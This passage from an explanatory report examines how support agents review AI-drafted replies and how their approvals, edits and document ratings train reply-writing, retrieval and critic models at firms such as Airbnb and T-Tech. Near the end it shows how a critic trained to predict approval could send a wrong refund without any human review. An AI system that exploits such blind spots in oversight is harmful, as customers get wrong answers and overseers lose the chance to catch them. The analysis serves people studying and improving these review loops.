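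Of 11,069 chats that the AI began, a monitoring algorithm passed 52.7 percent to the supervising agent. Agents took over another 12.3 percent on their own initiative, and the AI finished the remaining 35 percent alone. So agents stepped into about a quarter of the chats that the algorithm had left with the AI. This doesn't show how often they caught wrong answers, because the researchers didn't establish which chats contained wrong answers, and agents also took over when customers seemed frustrated. Customers came back about as often after chats the AI finished alone as after similar chats handled by people, which is somewhat reassuring, though this measure wouldn't detect an overgenerous refund.

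A company can't calculate the catch rate from its approval records alone, because it needs an independent way to know which drafts were wrong. Checking replies against the company's own records settles only some cases. When Stoianov and colleagues had an AI system check 8,680 factual claims from support agents' replies, it could not fully verify about a quarter of them. Those claims were not necessarily false, since about half concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the AI's sources, and the agent may have seen the full record. A company using this method to look for wrong approvals would have to leave many approvals undecided. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in drafts as a test, avoid this problem.

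### Errors the support agent cannot see

Agents can't detect some errors when they approve a draft. If the rental company changes its refund rule on Monday but doesn't tell its staff until Thursday, an agent who approves a refund under the old rule on Tuesday makes a mistake despite following every available instruction.

Other errors become apparent only after the chat ends. A draft might promise a refund within five days, and the customer complains a week later that it hasn't arrived. In the Taobao experiment, 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, though many of those customers will have received a correct answer the first time. Unless someone links a complaint to the original approval, the wrong reply stays in the training data and can shape the next round of drafts.

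Errors that agents cannot see limit how many wrong drafts careful reading can catch. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong drafts in the earlier example contain such errors, and agents catch 60 percent of the other 80. They then catch 48 of the 100, and the share of approvals that are wrong rises from 5.3 to 6.7 percent. A test using only visible errors would still give a catch rate of 60 percent.

### Speed, pay and the effort of editing

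Finding a visible error takes time that support agents may not have. The Taobao agents handled about three chats at once and were paid per chat resolved, with a multiplier for quality. For the types of chat the AI could handle, they earned the same whether they took over or let it finish, even though taking over was more work. It seems likely that different pay would have led agents to step in more often, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

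The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists abandoned an initially correct judgement after wrong AI advice about 7 percent of the time. Time pressure barely changed that rate but made the resulting errors worse. The 7 percent can't be compared directly with the physicians' miss rate of two-thirds, because it covers only cases where the pathologist had already reached the right answer. Support agents usually see the draft before working out their own answer.

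The effort of correcting a draft also affects whether agents approve it. Beck and colleagues required a random half of their participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants missed more errors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 percent against 66 percent for the others.

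So extra effort can let more errors through without making approvals less reliable. Suppose support agents review 100 wrong drafts and 900 correct ones, and a similar requirement lowers their catch rate from 60 to 55 percent and their needless rejections from 20 to 10 percent. They would approve 45 wrong drafts instead of 40, and 810 correct ones instead of 720. Five more customers would receive a wrong reply, but the share of approvals that are wrong would stay at 5.3 percent.

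Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, told the college that small edits are easier than writing from scratch, but that changing three-quarters of a draft may take more time and energy than starting again. He guesses that a draft becomes substantially useful when clinicians have to edit less than 30 percent of it. If support agents work the same way, they will often throw out a draft that is bad throughout. They are probably more likely to miss a single wrong figure in an otherwise good reply, like the $600 in the warm, well-written draft.

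## Training the reply-writing model on approvals and edits

When a support agent misses an error, the effect on the next model depends on how the company turns the ticket into training data. The same approval can make the wrong refund more likely or have no effect.

### One ticket, four records

Suppose the agent on the refund ticket compares the two drafts and marks the warm $600 draft as better because of its tone. Its main sentences are "We're so sorry your trip fell through. You will receive a full refund of $600." Before sending it, the agent notices the mistake and changes "full" to "half" and "$600" to "$300". The company can make four different training records from this.

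| Type of record | What it contains | What it favours here |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The ticket and the reply that the agent sent | The warm $300 reply |
| Pair from the comparison | The draft marked as better and the other draft | The warm $600 draft over the curt $300 draft |
| Pair from the edit | The edited reply and the original draft | The warm $300 reply over the warm $600 draft |
| Edit cost | The original draft and the amount of editing | Drafts that need less editing than this one |

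The two preference pairs favor different refund amounts. In the comparison, the replies differ in both tone and amount, and the preferred reply has the wrong amount. The edit keeps the tone the same, so a model can learn only from the change in amount. When an agent makes an edit, it therefore gives a more precise training signal than a comparison.

If the agent misses the mistake and sends the draft unchanged, the imitation record contains the wrong refund, the edit cost is zero, and the draft and sent reply form a pair of identical replies.

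### Imitating the reply that was sent

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives π(y | x), the probability that the model writes reply y when its input is x. The input x includes the customer's message, the booking and the retrieved documents.

Imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning, makes the sent reply more probable. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss:

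L_imitation = −log π(y | x)

If the model gives "$300" a 25 percent chance at the point where the amount belongs, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. Raising the chance to 50 percent reduces that amount to 0.69. The arithmetic would be the same for "$600", because the formula has no term for whether the reply is correct.

A model can learn a great deal about a company's work by imitating its employees. Borovkov and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on logs of T-Tech's support agents. In 65.48 percent of test cases, the model's next action matched what a human did, including the details, with some tolerance for differences in wording. The best of the larger models that had received only written instructions managed 32.93 percent.

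One weakness of imitation is that it includes no examples of what to avoid. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the preferred replies from a public set of preference pairs. The rejected replies also became more probable, sometimes more so than the preferred ones. This makes sense because good and bad replies to the same message share most of their vocabulary and format. Training on a polite reply that promises a $300 refund also makes other polite refund messages more likely, probably including some that promise $600.

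Another weakness of imitation is that support agents know things the model doesn't. If an agent reads the check-in date on a screen the model can't access and writes "$300", training on that reply teaches the model to produce an amount without the evidence for it. Stoianov and colleagues examined 2,760 human replies at T-Tech and could trace every claim and question to the assistant's own sources in only 54.8 percent of them.

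The team tried to fix this by having a model rewrite each reply using only the supported claims. An assistant trained on the rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in 55.2 percent of test cases, compared with 80.4 percent for one trained on filtered examples from a larger AI model. Cutting the unsupported claims may have removed much of what made the replies useful. The team eventually used human replies as partial references, giving credit only for the claims it could verify.

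*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose developers restrict the use of human replies even further. They use the replies only as examples of natural phrasing and take all facts and actions from the AI's original conversation, because human agents have different permissions from the AI and may be at a different stage of the case.

### Learning from a preferred and a rejected reply

Preference training uses the rejected reply as well. The older approach trains a separate model to score replies and then trains the writing model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the scoring model. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, trains directly on preference pairs with this loss:

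L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))])

The preferred reply is w and the rejected one is l. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model made before this training, so each fraction measures how much more or less probable a reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy.

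At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two fractions, so training can also reduce it by making both replies less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

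Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a message changes neither the preferences nor the best model under their objective. Preference pairs can therefore show which of two replies is better, but not whether either is good enough to send to a customer.

An unedited approval has no effect at all on DPO when the pairs come from edits. The "preferred" reply and the "rejected" reply are the same text, so the two terms in the square brackets cancel. The loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does. The gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, is proportional to:

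∇log π(w | x) − ∇log π(l | x)

When w and l are identical, this is zero and the model doesn't change. Hong and colleagues simply removed identical pairs from their data.

An unedited approval can therefore train the reply-writing model through imitation but not through edit-based DPO, so a wrong draft that an agent sends unedited has no effect on DPO training. But DPO also can't use most of the good approvals wherever agents usually leave the drafts they use unchanged, as they did at Alibaba.

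Airbnb has trained on agents' edits in a related system, which writes case notes for support agents rather than replies to customers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which saved each note before and after an agent edited it. Some edits reflect personal taste, so an AI judge and human reviewers kept only the pairs where the edit clearly improved the note. When an edited note failed the first quality check, a more powerful AI model rewrote it.

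Training on these pairs raised the average score for completeness, truthfulness and conciseness from 0.879 to 0.885. The gain is statistically significant but tiny, and nearly all of it came from completeness. Truthfulness was already at 0.995, so it had little room to improve. An AI model rewrote some of the edits, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the agents' own corrections.

### Airbnb's method, step by step

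Airbnb trained its reply-writing model with odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong and colleagues introduced. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred reply, adds a penalty based on the rejected one, and doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

ORPO starts from P, the geometric mean of the probabilities of a reply's tokens. A 15-token reply with an average of 0.3 has a total probability of 0.3 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 14 in a billion, and a longer reply with the same average would have an even smaller total. Averaging makes replies of different lengths comparable. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, describes this as a form of length control.

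The method then converts each average into odds and compares them:

odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

L_preference = −log σ(log[odds(w) / odds(l)])

L_ORPO = L_imitation + λ × L_preference

λ determines how much weight the preference gets. Suppose the preferred reply has an average token probability of 0.3 and the rejected reply has 0.2.

1. The preferred reply's odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43.
2. The rejected reply's odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.
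3. The odds ratio, before rounding, is 1.71.
4. Applying σ to the logarithm of 1.71 gives 1.71 / 2.71 = 0.63.
5. The preference loss is −log 0.63 = 0.46.

If the two probabilities were swapped, the odds ratio would be 0.58 and the loss would be 1.00. Training would then adjust the model more strongly, because it would be giving the wrong reply the higher probability.

The imitation loss for the preferred reply, also averaged over its tokens, is −log 0.3 = 1.20. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. With λ at 0.1, the preference loss adds less than 0.05 to the total. ORPO at these values is therefore mostly imitation, and it pushes the preferred reply's average token probability up about 23 times as hard as it pushes the rejected reply's down.

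In the refund ticket comparison, ORPO trains the model to copy the $600 draft, including the wrong amount. Requiring that the agent also used the preferred draft makes the signal stronger, and Zhao and colleagues found that this improved citations but reduced helpfulness somewhat. The requirement would still let through any $600 draft that the agent both preferred and sent.

### Treating edits as a cost

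A company can also train the assistant to write drafts that need less editing. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) measured editing by the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) divided this number by the length of the draft.

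If we count whole words for simplicity, the two sentences in the refund draft contain 15 words. Correcting the refund changes two of them, so the measured change is 2/15, or 0.13. If an agent instead leaves the wrong amount and deletes the seven-word apology, the measured change is 7/15, or 0.47. The cosmetic edit counts more than three times as much as the $300 correction because the measure depends on how much text changed, not on how serious the mistake was.

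To train on these costs, engineers first fit a model f that predicts how much editing a draft will need. They choose f to minimize the average of:

(f(x, y) − c)²

Here c is the cost that they observed. They then train the writing model to minimize the average of:

f(x, y) + β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The second term discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point, because the predictions are less reliable farther away. As a further precaution, Misra and colleagues replace the predicted cost with the highest cost plausible given the data. This is impractical to compute in general, so they analysed the method mathematically but didn't run it.

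An unedited approval is evidence that the draft was fine, so this method can learn from the large majority of approvals that edit-based DPO ignores. For the same reason, it would learn that the $600 draft was perfect if an agent sent it unchanged.

Gao and colleagues' system learns from edits without retraining the model. It uses a language model to describe the preference behind an edit, such as "bullet points", and adds that description to the instructions for similar tasks later. People can read and correct the description, which they can't do with a change to billions of parameters. A support team could spot a learned instruction such as "promise full refunds" and delete it.

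### What the mathematics assumes about editors

Misra and colleagues compare imitation, DPO and the cost method by how close each can get to the best possible model. They define the best model as the one whose replies need the least editing on average, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If support agents always approve the $600 draft and always wrongly change $300 to $600, a model that promises $600 counts as better than one that promises $300. The results therefore concern how well a model satisfies the editors, and they extend to accuracy only if the editors reliably fix inaccurate replies.

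The analysis also assumes that editors are more likely to change a worse reply into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much more probable the better reply is under the best model. It assumes they have at least some minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft into the ideal reply in a single edit. For DPO, the pairs must cover the kinds of replies that the trained model might write. All the results assume that training could produce the best model.

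According to the theorem on imitation, more data helps only up to a point. After that, the model still keeps a share of the flaws that editors left in the replies it learns to copy. Each edit closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the original model's replies and the best model's. If γ is 0.8, at most 20 percent of the gap remains, but if γ is 0.1, as much as 90 percent could.

DPO has no such floor, because an edit that improves a draft without perfecting it still shows which of the two replies is better. With enough of these pairs, the model can in theory get as close to the best one as desired, but it may need a very large number if the pairs cover the possible replies poorly.

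With enough data, the method that learns from the size of edits can also bring its error as close to zero as desired. It needs less data when the original model already writes good replies reasonably often and when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern. Because it uses the size of edits, it doesn't depend on the assumptions about their direction.

### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on summaries and emails, with a language model acting as the editor. Each type of document had hidden preferences, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful". A strong editor revised the draft to meet all of them, while a weak editor applied only some, picked at random. The training data contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each kind of editor.

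The researchers then measured how much a strong editor changed 200 new drafts from each trained model. Lower figures are better, and a figure above 1 means the editor made more changes than the draft had words.

| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
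| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation behaved much as the theorem predicts. Training on a strong editor's summaries cut the amount of editing by more than 40 percent, while training on a weak editor's barely helped. DPO did better than imitation with weak editors, but the evidence for summaries is limited because imitation's result varied by 0.19 between runs, and the two methods scored nearly the same with a different language model as the test editor (0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for DPO).

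DPO also made summaries worse than no training when it learned from strong editors. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed these repetitions before scoring. Combining imitation with DPO worked far better for summaries, but for emails with a weak editor it did no better than no training. The switching method tries all the trained models on live requests and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was rarely the best method, but it avoided the worst failures.

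Misra and colleagues didn't study support agents, but a hurried agent may resemble a weak editor. Someone with three chats open might correct one phrase and leave two other problems in the reply. If so, a company that trains its model to imitate edited replies would also train it on the remaining problems, and adding preference pairs would be useful.

However, the comparison probably overstates how useful hurried agents' edits are. The simulated weak editor skipped preferences at random, so across thousands of drafts it corrected every kind of flaw some of the time. People miss some kinds of error much more often than others, as the experiment on emissions figures showed. If agents almost never correct out-of-date refund rules, their edits give these methods almost no examples of the new rules to learn from.

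Simulated editors may also be more inclined to edit than people are. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 always changed a draft when asked to edit it, even if the draft already met the preferences, so they had to add a separate step to decide whether it needed editing. The hidden preferences in these experiments concerned style and format, so the results provide little evidence about whether edits can teach a model to offer the right refund.

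### What Airbnb gained

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant on tickets from the end of Airbnb's pilot with real support agents.

| Version | Helpfulness | Response correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.658 | 0.851 |
| Further training on offline annotations | 0.691 | 0.868 |
| Further training on live annotations | 0.713 | 0.882 |

Airbnb had already fine-tuned the baseline model by imitation and then with ORPO, using older annotations. The table therefore shows the benefit of another round of training, which may be smaller than the benefit of starting the loop.

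The share of incorrect replies fell from 14.9 percent to 11.8 percent, a worthwhile improvement. But the version trained on offline annotations achieved more than half of that reduction. Live annotation accounts for at most the remaining 1.4 points, because the live-trained version had the advantage of learning from the pilot that supplied the test tickets. Airbnb also updated the search and ranking models, so finding better documents could have produced some of the gain. The figures therefore don't show how much ORPO contributed.

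In direct comparisons, people preferred the newly trained assistant's reply 60.12 percent of the time and the baseline's 33.32 percent. The adoption rate rose by 4.5 percent, but Zhao and colleagues don't give the starting rate or say whether the rise is in percentage points. If the rate started at 50 percent, it could have risen to either 54.5 or 52.3 percent. Either way, the rise is much smaller than the preference gap, probably because a slight improvement to a good or bad draft often doesn't change whether an agent uses it.

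Zhao and colleagues also tried the training data on four other models. The models' sizes are given in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Size | Helpfulness without the new training | Helpfulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.373 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.379 | 0.606 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.672 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.632 | 0.644 |

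Training improved the small models much more than the large ones, which hardly changed. After training, the smallest model scored about as well as the largest did without it. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect on helpfulness at 70 billion parameters as mixed, although their figures show a slight gain. They suggest that the new training may interact with what the larger model had already learned.

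A likely explanation is that larger models can already do much of what the annotations teach, such as giving a support reply the right form and using the documents. If so, a company using a current large model should expect gains closer to 0.01 than to 0.25. The small models' gains still matter for companies that want a cheap, fast assistant. The scores come from AI judges, one of which Airbnb had trained on human preferences, so they measure how much experts would probably like a reply rather than whether it is right.

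### T-Tech's corrections

T-Tech tested how to combine its agents' corrections with ordinary logs. When an agent rejected a proposal, Borovkov and colleagues stored what the agent did instead as an example to imitate. They collected corrections for a week, mixed them with historical logs in different proportions, and trained a model on each mixture. They then tested how well each model predicted the agent's next action on ordinary cases and on 2,500 cases in which agents had rejected a proposal.

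| Historical logs | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary cases | Accuracy on previously rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 69.77% | 21.76% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 59.10% | 17.60% |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 67.25% | 22.92% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |

Adding 40,000 corrections to the full set of logs raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.88 to 25.72 percent, or from about 372 cases to 643. Accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed. This is good evidence that a model can learn from corrections without getting worse at ordinary cases.

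The model may have gained some of the 271 extra matches by learning agents' habits, such as softening a message or making an optional check, rather than by making fewer errors. A prediction counted as accurate when it matched the agent's correction, and more than a third of rejected proposals at T-Tech had already been acceptable.

The team also turned the same kind of feedback into preference pairs that ranked the agent's correction above the rejected proposal. Training on these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.03 percent after imitation to 69.97 percent after DPO, and to 68.73 percent after a variant called anchored preference optimization.

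Borovkov and colleagues offer three explanations. The pairs came only from rejected proposals, so training concentrated on difficult cases and neglected ordinary ones. Many pairs recorded a difference in taste as an error in the proposal. Certain kinds of pairs also recurred, such as an agent clicking a button when the assistant had proposed a message. A model can reduce its loss on those by clicking more often everywhere, without learning when a click is right. All three explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them separately.

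Airbnb's better results with ORPO are consistent with this. Airbnb compared whole replies, kept an imitation term in the loss, and included older data in the training set. T-Tech's preference training scored single actions, many of which can be right or wrong depending on what the assistant does next. Other companies may find corrections safer to use as examples to imitate than as preference pairs, at least until they can separate corrections that fix errors from those that reflect preferences.

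### Why old data stays in the mix

Corrections are a skewed sample of a support agent's work because they include few of the routine tickets that make up most of it. A model trained only on corrections can lose skills it had. Training only on recent annotations creates a similar problem, since a few weeks of tickets may include hardly any examples of a rare issue.

In T-Tech's results, older logs seem to help with difficult cases too. Trained on 40,000 corrections, the model got 19.96 percent of previously rejected cases right with 40,000 logs and 25.74 percent with 100,000. But the mixture of 100,000 logs and 10,000 corrections did surprisingly badly on ordinary cases, scoring ten points below the model trained on the same logs and twice as many corrections. Borovkov and colleagues don't explain this gap, and it is a reason not to read much into small differences between the mixtures.

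Airbnb trained its writing model on equal parts new and old examples. Zhao and colleagues found that mixing old and new data helped most clearly in document ranking, where it improved precision by 8 percent on historical data and 4 percent on recent data, compared with training on new data alone.

When rules change, old examples can teach the model outdated answers. At the invented rental company, the older half of the examples would include many replies that followed the old refund rule, and the newer half would have to outweigh them. T-Tech retrains on a rolling window of recent records, which eventually removes replies based on an old rule but also removes old examples of rare problems. It would be more selective to delete only the replies that relied on a policy that has since changed. Airbnb's annotations should make this easier, because they record which documents the support agent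 found relevant to each reply.

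## Updating what the assistant looks up and when it acts without review

Support agents' ratings of documents also train the search and ranking models. Their decisions to accept or reject replies can train another model that determines when the assistant may act without review. So an approval can change what the next version looks up and how much of its work people check, as well as how it writes.

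### Turning document ratings into better search

At Airbnb, passages that an agent marks "relevant" or "helpful", along with any content the agent supplies, become positive examples for that customer's message. Passages the agent marks as not relevant or not helpful become hard negatives, which are wrong passages that seemed relevant enough for the assistant to retrieve. Zhao and colleagues also use random passages from the same training batch as easy negatives. Training moves the message's list of numbers closer to those of the positive passages and further from those of the negatives.

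The ranking model learns from the same ratings, without the easy negatives, to label each passage "relevant" or "not relevant". A passage's score is the probability the model assigns to "relevant".

For the refund ticket, deleting the old help article is simpler and more reliable than using it as a hard negative to teach the search model to avoid it. An agent who marks the article as relevant makes it a positive example instead. Even a correct rating may not help much, because training that pushes the old article away will tend to push the similarly worded current policy away too.

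Zhao and colleagues measure the two models separately. Recall@75 is the share of relevant documents that the search places in its top 75, out of about 10,000. Precision@8 is the share of the eight top-ranked documents that are relevant. If a ticket has four relevant documents and the search misses one, recall@75 is 0.75. If the other three reach the top eight, precision@8 is 0.375.

| Version | Recall@75 | Precision@8 |
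|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.634 | 0.357 |
| Further training on offline annotations | 0.670 | 0.394 |
| Further training on live annotations | 0.708 | 0.410 |

After training on live annotations, the search missed about 29 percent of relevant documents, down from 37 percent. On average, 3.3 of the eight documents passed to the writing model were relevant, up from 2.9. Training on offline annotations produced about half of the gain in recall and 70 percent of the gain in precision, so a large part of the benefit came from further training on either kind of annotation.

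These scores also depend on which documents agents marked as relevant. Agents could rate only documents that they or the assistant had found, so a useful document that nobody found wouldn't count as missed. If agents marked an out-of-date article as relevant, a search model would score higher for finding it.

### When to change the knowledge base and not the model

A missing-knowledge report shows that an agent needed something the assistant didn't have, but the right repair depends on why it was missing. For the refund ticket, there are several possibilities:

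| What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| The knowledge base doesn't contain the new policy | An editor adds it |
| It contains both rules, and the old one ranks higher | An editor removes the old article |
| It contains the new policy, but the search doesn't find it | Engineers retrain the search model, or an editor rewords the policy |
| The assistant can't see the check-in date | Engineers give it access to the booking |
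| The assistant has the right policy and date but still promises $600 | Engineers train the writing model on the corrected reply |

Only the last problem clearly calls for retraining the writing model. An edit to the knowledge base can take effect at the next search, while retraining takes weeks. Training on many $300 replies could also make the model keep giving half refunds after the next policy change.

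*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a system for maintaining the documents that an AI assistant searches, and gives an example of such a repair. The assistant found no authoritative source for a statistical question, so a technical paper was added to the knowledge base. The assistant then cited that paper when a related question came up, with no change to its code or instructions.

Adding a document helps only if the search can find it. A customer who writes "my plans have changed" may use none of the words in a policy notice. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) turn factual corrections from users into short knowledge-base entries. They test each entry by asking the working assistant the original question and several paraphrases, and revise the entry until the assistant finds it. In two business support systems, this made corrections easier to find and more likely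 to appear in answers than the alternatives they tested did.

Companies can also look for gaps without asking agents to report them. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues sorted the roughly 2,190 claims in agents' replies that their AI checker couldn't fully support. About 580 involved general information missing from the documents, and 480 involved how to handle a case, such as whether support could reconsider a decision. The rest were about customers' records. For those, the assistant needed better access to data rather than a new help article.

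One unsupported claim was about how long a customer would wait for a status update after meeting a promotion's requirements, and an editor added the missing 96-hour rule. Editors look for the answer in other company documents and, if they can't find it, ask the team responsible, rather than just copying what the agent wrote. This caution is necessary because about a third of the items the checker flagged in a test on 100 examples were not gaps, though it found 90 percent of the real ones.

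After a policy change, the checker will flag correct promises of $300 if the knowledge base still has only the old rule. An editor can discover the new rule from those flags, as long as some agents already know it.

Better documents don't always improve the answers. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced their final assistant's search results with the right passages for 207 conversations, the share of answers that an AI judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent. But that assistant searched only 12 files, which is much easier than finding the right document among Airbnb's 10,000.

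### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a systematic way to choose between these repairs, for an assistant that answers a financial company's customers directly. The assistant searches a collection of help entries, ranks them, and then uses a language model to select one, ask a clarifying question or hand over to a person. When it fails, the team replays the conversation and checks each step:

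1. If the right entry is not among the 50 that the search returned, the team improves the search or adds an entry.
2. If the right entry is there but ranks too low, it becomes a positive example for the ranking model, with seven high-ranking wrong entries as hard negatives.
3. If the right entry ranks well but the language model makes the wrong choice, the team creates a preference pair from the right and wrong decisions.

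In an early diagnostic test with 309 questions, the search returned the right entry 97 percent of the time, but the ranking model put it first only 56 percent of the time. The language model could read the top 20 entries and chose the right one for 81 percent of questions. Replacing that model with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point, which suggested that the ranking needed more attention. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might make a bigger difference.

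The team retrained the ranking model on 492 questions and separately trained the decision model with DPO on 117 preference pairs. The preferred decision was to ask a clarifying question instead of giving an unsuitable entry in 53 pairs, to give a better entry instead of a wrong one in 38, and to answer instead of asking a needless question in 26. The team then tested each change on 200 held-out conversations, counting a conversation as correct only if every turn was acceptable.

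| Version | Correct conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking and decision models | 173 | 86.5% |
| New ranking model only | 177 | 88.5% |
| New decision model only | 181 | 90.5% |
| Both | 185 | 92.5% |

The new ranking model put the right entry first 79.2 percent of the time, up from 69.4 percent, but this produced only four more correct conversations, probably because the right entry was already in the top ten 96.6 percent of the time and the decision model could often find it there.

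The paper does not claim that these results are statistically significant. Even if four conversations improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce four changes in the same direction one time in eight. The decision model's gain of eight conversations is more promising, especially since it was trained on so few pairs.

DPO may have worked here, unlike at T-Tech, because the pairs came from reviewed failures rather than agents' raw rejections. The pairs also trained the model against both answering too readily and asking too many questions. Careful selection may matter more than the number of pairs.

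However, human and AI reviewers prepared these examples from past conversations, so the test doesn't show how well live annotations by support agents would work. The reviewers also judged answers against the company's help entries, which could be out of date.

In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2026) studied 495 thumbs-down ratings that employees of the chip company NVIDIA gave an internal assistant over three months. They attributed 5.25 percent of the failures to sending the question to the wrong specialist component and about 3.2 percent to rewording it badly. The other 91.5 percent remain unexplained, though they suspect the causes lie mostly in search, ranking and writing.

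Shukla and colleagues addressed the two problems they identified. For choosing the component, a small fine-tuned model matched the 96 percent accuracy of a model almost nine times its size, so the gain was in speed and cost. For rewording, accuracy rose from 73.8 to 77.5 percent, but the test questions were artificial, generated from four real mistakes. The loop improved the parts whose failures were easiest to identify, and those failures accounted for fewer than one in ten complaints.

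### T-Tech's three stages

Approvals can also determine when an assistant no longer needs approval. Borovkov and colleagues describe how T-Tech moves a type of support work towards automation in three stages:

1. **Logging.** The system records what agents see and do, typically for a week or at least one business cycle. Engineers train a first model to predict the agent's next action.
2. **Copilot.** The model proposes actions, and agents accept or correct the ones that affect customers.
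3. **Selective automation.** A second model, the critic, scores each of those proposals. The assistant carries out the high-scoring ones and leaves the rest to an agent.

The third stage begins with a trial period in which an agent must approve the final step of every case. The agent can reject that step and fix earlier mistakes before closing the chat. Later, the assistant can finish cases by itself, although T-Tech can keep the final check until the assistant ends them reliably enough. A new type of work can reach selective automation within two weeks.

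The paper's main text lists sending a message among the actions the assistant can take alone after a high score, but its ethics statement says that messages require explicit human approval. The main text is probably closer to what happened, since T-Tech reports that 45 percent of sessions finished without an agent's involvement.

### The critic and the threshold

The critic starts from the same language model as the model that proposes actions. Engineers fine-tune it on agents' past decisions. It reads the case and the proposed action and produces one word, "accept" or "reject". The probability it gives to "accept" is the score, c, and the rule for acting alone is:

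act if c(case, action) ≥ τ, otherwise hand over to an agent

To set the threshold τ, T-Tech looks at proposals that agents have already judged. Among those that score above the threshold, the share that agents accepted must exceed a target, such as 90 percent. Suppose a company tries several thresholds on 1,000 past proposals:

| Threshold | Proposals at or above it | Accepted by agents | Share accepted |
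|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 624 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 516 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 455 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 285 | 95% |

A threshold of 0.8 automates half of the actions and meets the target on average. Agents accepted only 170 of the 200 proposals that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, or 85 percent, but the highest-scoring proposals made up the difference. The target also applies to single actions rather than to whole cases. If a case needs five actions and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being acceptable, all five will be acceptable only 59 percent of the time. T-Tech therefore has good reason to watch how often agents reject the final step during the trial period.

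In offline tests, the critic's precision (roughly how often its verdicts matched the agents') was 74.68 percent, compared with 70.84 percent when using the action model's own confidence as the score. So agents' decisions contained useful information, but the critic was far from perfect even at predicting what agents would do. To compensate, the system uses a high threshold and automates only the highest-scoring proposals.

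### A prediction of approval

The critic estimates whether an agent would accept an action. If agents often overlook a certain kind of error, the critic learns to give actions with that error high scores.

Suppose agents approve 95 percent of drafts like the warm $600 one, because few of them notice the amount, and 85 percent of drafts like the $300 one, because some find it curt. A critic that predicted these approval rates perfectly would score the drafts 0.95 and 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would send the incorrect $600 refund without review and ask a person to check the correct $300 one.

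At first, this would barely increase the number of wrong refunds, since agents were already approving nearly all of those drafts. But agents would no longer see the drafts, so the company would lose the occasional rejection. Before automation, one agent in 20 noticed the mistake, and those rejections might have led someone to the old help article.

### Returning a failing issue to human review

T-Tech groups cases by issue and trains a separate action model and critic for each group, which limits the damage from a bad critic. Groups with too few examples stay in the copilot stage. For the other groups, the company monitors the estimated share of acceptable actions, how often agents reject final steps or make corrections, customer satisfaction, and how often customers return.

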